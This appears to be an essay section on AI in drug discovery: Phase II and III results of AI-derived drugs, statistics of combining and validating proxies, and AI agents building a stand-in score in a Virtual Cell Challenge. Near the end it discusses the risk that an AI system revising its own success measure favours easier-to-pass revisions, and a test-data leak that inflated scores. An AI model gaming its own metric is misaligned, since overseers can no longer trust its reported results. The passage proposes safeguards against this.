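Rentosertib is the best test so far of AI's ability to choose a target, because AI both chose its target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients within three to four years of diagnosis. Software from Insilico Medicine ranked possible targets using several kinds of biological data, published research and ageing clocks. The top-ranked target was TNIK, a protein that researchers had studied mostly in cancer. Other software then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the team went from finding the target to nominating a drug in about 18 months, and that the drug reduced fibrosis in animals.

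In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 patients took the drug on different schedules (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day), and 17 patients took the placebo. Safety was the primary endpoint. The secondary endpoints included forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by the Insilico team, gives these results for the 60 mg once-a-day and placebo groups.

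| Group | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 |

An increase is striking because approved drugs for this disease only slow the decline. But the estimated benefit over placebo is about 119 mL, and combining the two groups' intervals gives a 95% range of roughly −10 to +250 mL, so the result is compatible with no benefit. It also comes from the dose that did best out of three.

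IntuitionLabs reports that 67% of the high-dose group finished treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and that seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems. Four of the seven were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. If the patients who stopped were doing worse than the others, the average could make rentosertib look more effective than it is.

Other measurements support the drug. Blood levels of several proteins involved in scarring fell, and these falls correlated with changes in lung capacity. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the hospital that led the trial, reports that patients on the high dose also coughed less. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, said in a statement from Insilico Medicine that the groups were small and the findings needed testing in larger trials.

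According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the first patient in that Phase III trial took rentosertib in September 2026. About 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The registry lists the main results as due in October 2029, more than six years after the Phase IIa trial began enrolling patients. AI may have saved Insilico a year or two in the laboratory, but the trials still have to run long enough for patients' lungs to change.

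### Drugs that did not work

BEN-2293, an ointment with an AI-chosen target, did not significantly reduce itch or inflammation in a 28-day eczema trial in 91 adults. The ointment was safe, but BenevolentAI dropped it. The company's software had searched a large network of facts about genes, drugs and diseases and suggested blocking a family of proteins called Trk receptors to treat eczema. Blocking them may not work, or too little of the drug may have reached them through the skin.

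Verge Genomics used AI to look for ALS targets in data from human tissue, the kind of starting point Scannell favours, but its drug VRG50635 missed its main efficacy goal in an early trial. Neurofilament, the marker of nerve damage that fell in patients on tofersen, unexpectedly rose.

Recursion's founders found REC-994, an existing compound, by using software to compare images of diseased and healthy cells. They hoped it would treat cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain. In a Phase II trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Each group had about 20 patients, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and symptoms did not clearly improve. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the drug as safe, but with little evidence that it worked. Longer follow-up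 did not confirm the early trend, and Recursion stopped development in May 2025.

Recursion has had a more promising result with REC-4881, a cancer drug from Takeda that Recursion's AI matched to an inherited disease in which people develop hundreds of polyps in the bowel. PharmaVoice reports that polyp burden fell by a median of 43% after three months. But that analysis included only 12 patients, and there was no placebo group.

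Designing a drug quickly doesn't guarantee even early success. In January 2020, DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter a human trial, after less than a year of exploratory research. Its developer dropped it after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable, so the reason for dropping it may have had little to do with the design.

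### Phase III results

At least five treatments with some claim to the AI label have reported Phase III results.

| Treatment and disease | What AI did | Phase III result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, compared with 11–13% on placebo |
| Baricitinib, COVID-19 | Suggested a new use for an arthritis drug | In the largest trial, 12% died, compared with 14% on usual care |
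| Dexmedetomidine film, agitation | Suggested a new use for a sedative | Less agitation within two hours in two trials |
| Intismeran autogene, melanoma | Chooses tumour mutations for each patient's vaccine | Longer time without recurrence |
| Ulotaront, schizophrenia | Classified the drug's effects on mouse behaviour | No better than placebo in two trials |

In 2022, the FDA approved both the dexmedetomidine film and baricitinib for COVID-19, which are old drugs with new uses. AIAIAI.FYI says that no AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval, which is true only if one excludes such drugs.

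Zasocitinib could be next, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. It blocks TYK2, which an approved psoriasis drug, deucravacitinib, already targets, so its success is almost no evidence about AI's ability to choose targets. About half of patients had clear or almost clear skin in deucravacitinib's main trials, so zasocitinib may well be a better molecule, although comparing separate trials is imprecise. But even its design relied heavily on physics-based simulation. The head of research at Nimbus, which discovered it, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

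The two old drugs were also fairly likely to work. Doctors already used dexmedetomidine to sedate patients. BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib in February 2020 because it might keep the coronavirus out of cells and reduce inflammation. The suggestion was impressively early, but the drug probably helped mainly by reducing inflammation, as some other anti-inflammatory drugs did.

The melanoma trial tested a personalised vaccine added to an existing immunotherapy. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as using AI to make decisions for individual patients rather than to develop a drug. The trial didn't compare mutations chosen by AI with mutations chosen another way, so it can't show how much the algorithm contributed.

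Ulotaront was the riskiest idea of the five. Researchers filmed mice in automated chambers and used machine learning to find compounds that changed the animals' behaviour as antipsychotics do. Ulotaront did this even though it doesn't block the D2 dopamine receptor. In a Phase II trial of 245 people, it reduced symptoms by 7.5 points more than placebo on a scale from 30 to 210. It then failed in two Phase III trials with about 900 people in total. Patients on placebo improved more than usual, which may have hidden a benefit. But mouse behaviour may instead be a poor proxy for schizophrenia, and AI had only made the mouse test easier to interpret.

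### What would show that AI predicts better

If AI had raised predictive validity, a larger share of AI-discovered drugs would pass Phase II, and those that passed would do at least as well in Phase III as other drugs. The improvement would also have to appear among drugs with new targets, compared with other companies' drugs that treat similar diseases and have similar genetic support. If AI had only made discovery faster, more drugs would reach trials sooner, but they would fail as often as before.

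A worthwhile improvement could be hard to detect. Suppose that developers advance candidates that score in the top 1 in 10,000, and that 28% of these pass Phase II when the correlation between score and utility is 0.5. In the normal model of drug screening, raising the correlation to 0.6 would increase the pass rate to about 43%. Researchers would need Phase II results for about 75 AI-discovered drugs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a fixed benchmark of 28%. If they instead compared AI-discovered drugs with similar drugs from other companies, they would need about 160 in each group, which is more than all the AI-enabled treatments that Haque and Sai-Palm counted. If AI doubled the pass rate to 56%, about 50 in each group would be enough.

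As with organs-on-chips, sealed predictions could give an answer sooner. AI systems would predict the result of every new Phase II trial, including trials of drugs they would have rejected.

There is fairly good evidence that AI helps chemists quickly design molecules with good drug-like properties, though easier targets may explain part of the high Phase I success rate. Evidence that AI chooses better biological ideas is weak. Rentosertib is promising, but BEN-2293 and VRG50635 failed, and no drug with a new target chosen by AI has yet succeeded in Phase III. Primack and Rychlewski cite a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". That fairly describes what patients have gained so far, but ten Phase II results are too few to rule out even a doubling of the success rate.

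Trials finishing now mostly test drugs discovered with the AI of five or more years ago. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico nominated rentosertib soon afterwards. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well drugs designed with today's much stronger systems will do.

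## Whether better prediction can make proxies more valid

The argument for replacing slow trials depends on the assumption that greater intelligence can find or build good proxies. The trial record of AI-discovered drugs is still too short to test that assumption. A more intelligent system could make proxies more valid by interpreting existing ones better, combining them, inventing new ones, or using pooled human data to learn which ones are reliable.

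### Reading existing proxies better

Random noise is one reason proxies predict badly. Scannell and colleagues note that when researchers repeat some laboratory tests, the results correlate at less than 0.7 with the original ones. If a test has a validity of 0.5 and its repeat runs have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four runs would raise its validity to 0.60, but no number of runs could raise it above 0.65. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990) describes the same effect in clinical research, where averaging several judges' ratings reduces random error and makes the ratings more valid.

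Software can remove some of this noise without repeating the experiment, for example by scoring microscope images more consistently than technicians do. It may also detect patterns that people miss. But errors that would remain however many times the experiment was repeated come from the animal or organoid model. Machine learning helped researchers detect ulotaront's effect on the behaviour of mice, but the drug still failed in people with schizophrenia.

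Working out which diseases a proxy is good for may help more. According to Scannell and colleagues, some blood cancers double in mass every one to four days, while some bowel cancers take ten weeks or more. Researchers have known since the 1960s that growth rate predicts how well a cancer responds to cell-killing drugs. In the 1970s they noticed that cancers also differ in how easily their cells die after DNA damage, but the field largely ignored this until the 1990s. Developers could therefore have recognised decades earlier that their fast-growing cell lines suited only a few cancers. An AI system that had read all the published research might have revealed the mismatch sooner, though developers would still have needed another test for slow-growing cancers.

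### The ceiling on combined proxies

Combining several mediocre proxies is more likely to produce a good one if they make different errors.

Let there be *k* proxies, each with validity *v*, and let every pair have a correlation of *r* with each other. Put all the scores, and clinical utility, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and add the scores up. The covariance of the total with utility is *kv*. The variance of the total is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each proxy contributes 1 and each proxy's overlap with every other contributes *r*. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

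validity of the combination = *kv* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*) = *v*√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

As *k* grows, this approaches *v*/√*r* but never exceeds it. Equal weights are best because the proxies are interchangeable. If scores and utility are jointly normal, no other method of combining the same scores, including a neural network, can do better. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the same formula for the average opinion of several experts.

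Two proxies that each have a validity of 0.5 have a combined validity of 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.53 if their correlation is 0.8. The table shows the combined validity for more than two proxies.

| Proxies combined, each with validity 0.5 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
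| Unlimited | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of correlated sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.8, ten proxies are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Researchers have rarely measured how strongly drug proxies correlate with one another. Human experts' judgments correlate highly, and Broomell and Budescu cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They attribute such agreement to shared information and similar training. AI models trained on the same public datasets probably share errors for the same reason, so using ten virtual cells may add little to using one.

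Even the low ceiling is worth something. Raising validity from 0.5 to 0.56 improves the best of 1,000 candidates about as much as screening four times as many. But it is usually better to add a proxy that makes different errors, even a weak one. For two proxies with validities *v*₁ and *v*₂,

squared validity of the best combination = (*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*rv*₁*v*₂) / (1 − *r*²).

If a developer has a mouse test with a validity of 0.5, adding an equally valid mouse test that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first would raise the combined validity to 0.53. Adding a human cell test instead, with a validity of only 0.3 but a correlation of 0.1 with the mouse test, would raise it to 0.56. Scannell and colleagues make a similar point about a dispute over cancer cell lines. Critics complained that different collections of cell lines gave conflicting results for the same drugs, but if the critics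 are right, pooling the results is more useful than it would be if the collections agreed.

A measurement that predicts nothing by itself can also help if it captures another proxy's error. For example, the amount of each drug that an organ-on-chip's plastic absorbs may be unrelated to the drug's value to patients. If absorption accounts for some of the chip's mistakes and has a correlation of −0.5 with its scores, correcting for it would raise a validity of 0.5 to 0.58. Greater intelligence should speed up the search for such corrections. Researchers can also learn how two proxies correlate without treating patients, by running the same compounds through both, but they need human results to learn how valid either proxy is.

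### Inventing new proxies

A new proxy can avoid the errors that the old ones share, as the replicon did for hepatitis C. AI systems can already suggest where to look for one. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Moskowitz describes asking Opus, one of Anthropic's models, to cure ageing. Opus proposed an automated farm for killifish, which live only a few months, on the grounds that researchers had plenty of possible treatments but no fast, reliable way to tell which ones worked. Moskowitz thinks this was a good answer, but points out that even a perfectly instrumented farm would measure ageing in fish rather than in people.

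More realistic models can show less benefit from a treatment. Scannell and colleagues describe mice engineered to develop cancer when a particular gene was switched on. Switching the gene off again helped the mice. In 2010, a team gave such mice unstable chromosomes, which made their tumours as genetically varied as advanced human ones, and most of the benefit disappeared. The new model probably resembled advanced human cancer more closely, but only because researchers already knew which feature of human tumours the old one lacked.

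Researchers in the Fast-MAS programme, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, chose their measurement before they chose a drug. About 90 people with anhedonia, the inability to enjoy normally pleasant things, took either a placebo or a drug that blocks the brain's kappa-opioid receptor. They then saw cues telling them that pressing a button would win money, avoid a loss or have no effect, while a scanner measured blood flow in a brain region involved in reward. The drug moved this measurement towards normal. Johnson & Johnson later tested the drug, now called aticaprant, as an additional treatment for depression, but ended the Phase III programme in 2025 because the drug did not work well enough.

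The scan may be a poor proxy, or it may be a good proxy for anhedonia but a weak predictor of the broader depression scores used in ordinary trials. One drug isn't enough to tell which is true, so the next question is how many drugs would be needed.

### How many drugs it takes to validate a proxy

Checking a proxy means comparing its scores with human results for many drugs. A standard approximation gives the number needed for an 80% chance of telling two correlations apart at the usual 5% significance level:

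number of drugs = (2.8 / (*z*₁ − *z*₂))² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)).

The table applies it to a proxy whose validity researchers want to distinguish from a fixed benchmark. The last column shows roughly what would happen if only candidates scoring in the top 10% on that proxy reached patients.

| True validity and benchmark | Drugs needed, no selection | Drugs needed, top 10% only |
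|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 29 | 145 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 380 | 1,700 |

Showing that a proxy is better than nothing is therefore fairly easy, but showing that it is better than a rival proxy is hard. Comparing two new proxies on separate sets of drugs takes about twice as many drugs for each. Testing both on the same drugs usually takes fewer, because an unusual set of drugs then affects both results.

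The human results also contain random error. If that error accounts for 20% of the variation in measured benefit, distinguishing a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes about 125 drugs instead of 80.

Few fields have that many. Scannell and colleagues think this kind of check is practical, though often expensive, where many drugs have gone into human trials. They know of examples for toxicity tests and cancer cell lines. Liver toxicity is a good candidate because hundreds of marketed drugs have a known record in patients. In Alzheimer's disease and ALS, where better proxies would be most valuable, so few drugs have worked that there are few successes to test a proxy against.

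The drugs in a field are also not fully independent, because drugs that share a mechanism can succeed or fail together. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis by Shih and colleagues that grouped about 10,000 drugs by mechanism and disease. Every drug succeeded in some groups, such as a class of kidney cancer drugs that block blood vessel growth, and every drug failed in others, such as NMDA receptor blockers for stroke and related diseases. Eighty drugs that share eight mechanisms may therefore provide little more evidence than eight unrelated drugs.

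An AI system that can invent proxies quickly also makes it easier to mistake luck for validity. If it generated 1,000 worthless proxies and checked them all against the same 20 drugs, the best would have an apparent validity of about 0.66 by chance. With 80 drugs, the figure would be about 0.35. Scannell and colleagues suggest developing a way of judging proxies on one set of past results and testing it on a second, unseen set. This is sound, but it doubles the number of drugs required, and the second set is no longer a fair test once researchers have used it to choose among many proxies.

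### A stand-in that AI agents learned

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that AI agents had improved a proxy using scarce feedback. The Virtual Cell Challenge gave each team at most two official scores a day. Over 34 days, the agents ran 4,550 experiments and received 47 official results. They judged nearly all their work with their own stand-in score. To calculate it, they set aside cell lines whose responses to perturbations were already public, predicted those responses as though they were unknown, and graded the predictions with the challenge's formula.

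The first version set aside two cell lines that closely resembled the training data. It overstated the official score about threefold, and its correlation with that score was only 0.24. The agents then switched to a stem cell line unlike the training data, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

Two weeks later, some real improvements began to lower the stand-in's score. One change raised the official score by 0.0115 but lowered the stand-in's by 0.010. The agents traced the problem to the number of RNA molecules counted per cell, which was about 54,000 in the stem cells and 20,000 in the challenge's cells, making the stem cell data much less noisy. After the agents randomly discarded some of the counts, the correlation was 0.88. A final version, which simulated the last round of the contest on nine cell lines, had a correlation of 0.76.

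The rise from 0.24 to about 0.8 is convincing because it is large enough to detect with only about 14 results, according to the formula above. Distinguishing 0.79 from 0.88 would take nearly 90 results. The better evidence for that last improvement is that the agents had found a specific fault and that the corrected version ranked four earlier entries in the right order.

The stand-in score was less reliable for small decisions. The two scores correlated highly over the month partly because both rose as the predictions improved. The final version of the stand-in correctly predicted which of two entries would score higher in 7 of 10 comparisons, and random guessing would do at least as well 17% of the time. After about 100 variants had been compared on the same data, the winner's apparent advantage often disappeared in the official score.

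A researcher also helped by noticing that one of the six parts of the official score was zero in every entry, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were improving it. The researcher had to raise the problem four times over three days before an entry scored above zero on that part, and the largest gain of the campaign followed.

This was a very favourable case for learning a proxy. The agents got the true score for each of their 47 submissions almost at once, whereas a company that got five clear Phase II results a year would need more than nine years to collect that many. The scoring formula was public, and both the stand-in and the official test measured RNA in cultured human cells, so the agents only had to make the conditions match. A bad entry harmed nobody, so the agents could use nine submissions to answer questions, even though they did not expect those submissions to raise the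 score. One of the nine led to the largest gain.

### The circularity objection

Both the validation arithmetic and the challenge indicate that better proxies require human data, which arrive only as fast as trials produce them. Teslo describes this as a feedback loop that can go no faster than its slowest part, the trial. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, calls it "all a bit circular", because AI could help validate markers that would shorten trials, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's pace.

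The article contrasts this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold learned from a large, clean, standardised collection of structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and biologists already had ways to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer patients' outcomes. Some of the necessary measurements don't exist. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure things such as primate lifespan on a large scale.

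One reply is that companies and universities have already run thousands of trials and learned little from them about proxies. The validation of bone density used only old trials, and AI could help researchers find, clean and combine more such data. It is unclear how much AI can help. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist whom Transformer quotes, doubts that anyone can organize some of the industry's old data. If nobody recorded a variable or stored a blood sample, no later analysis can recover the missing information. Scannell and colleagues add that some large failures, such as the effort to develop cancer drugs that blocked the IGF-1 receptor, were never publicly explained.

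Small early trials could also speed up the loop, because they can show within weeks or months whether a drug reaches its target and changes the biology of the disease. Teslo wants the US to copy Australia, where most early trials can begin after an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones. Adopting the Australian system would give AI much more human data to learn from, mostly on blood levels and biomarkers. These data would help validate animals and organoids as predictors of early human responses, but they wouldn't show whether those responses predict longer or better lives.

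Biobanks offer another way to avoid the wait. UK Biobank collected blood and health information from about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their medical records since. A researcher who invents a blood test today can run it on the stored samples and check whether it predicts who later fell ill. That shows whether the test is a marker of risk, but not whether it is a valid surrogate endpoint, because volunteers who take a drug differ in other ways from those who don't. Genetic variants can solve only part of this problem.

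Finally, what researchers learn from one drug can apply to the next. In some groups in Shih's analysis, every drug succeeded, which suggests that once a mechanism has worked in patients, a proxy only has to show that a new drug acts through it. This is probably the fastest way around the loop, but it becomes riskier the more a drug differs from existing ones. Lowering Lp(a) looked like a natural extension of lowering LDL, but the first large trial found no benefit.

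An AI system could therefore make a large early gain from existing human data before having to wait for new trials. It's hard to say how large, because nobody has tried to pool the data on that scale. The objection still holds for new mechanisms in diseases that progress slowly.

### Checking proxies against the real outcome

Even a validated proxy can stop working, especially when a powerful system searches for treatments that score well on it. Moskowitz proposes that AI systems for science should do most of their work with the cheapest proxy that the evidence supports, and audit it against evidence closer to the real goal. Some audits would follow a regular schedule, and others would start when predictions diverged from results, progress stalled or the best candidates all began to look alike. If an audit found a problem, the system would have to decide whether to search harder, change the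 proxy or build a new test.

The official scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge were audits of this kind, and they exposed faults in the stand-in within days. Audits in medicine are slower, because detecting that a proxy's validity had fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 would take human results for about 56 drugs, or 11 years at five drugs a year. Complete failure is easier to detect if the system states probabilities in advance. If it gives each of six drugs a 50% chance of success and all six fail, either the forecasts are too optimistic or an event with a probability below 2% has occurred. Audits can therefore detect a disastrous proxy fairly soon but would usually miss a gradual decline.

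Moskowitz worries most that a system allowed to revise its own measure of success may prefer revisions that make success easier to show. Something similar can happen unintentionally. During the campaign by Wang and colleagues, one model had been trained on the same data that the proxy used for testing. It scored almost perfectly, and 11 later variants inherited the flaw before the team discarded them and added automatic checks. Moskowitz suggests that different parties should propose, evaluate and approve changes to a proxy, that auditors should keep some test data secret, and that only people outside the system should be able to change its ultimate goal.

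An audit should also include some treatments that scored badly, because otherwise it can't show how many good ones the proxy would screen out. Giving patients an untested compound that looked toxic would be wrong, but researchers could take approved drugs that scored badly on the new proxy and compare those scores with the drugs' known effects in patients. When two proxies give conflicting predictions about a new drug that appears safe, a small trial of that drug would reveal more about both proxies than another trial of a drug that scored well on both.
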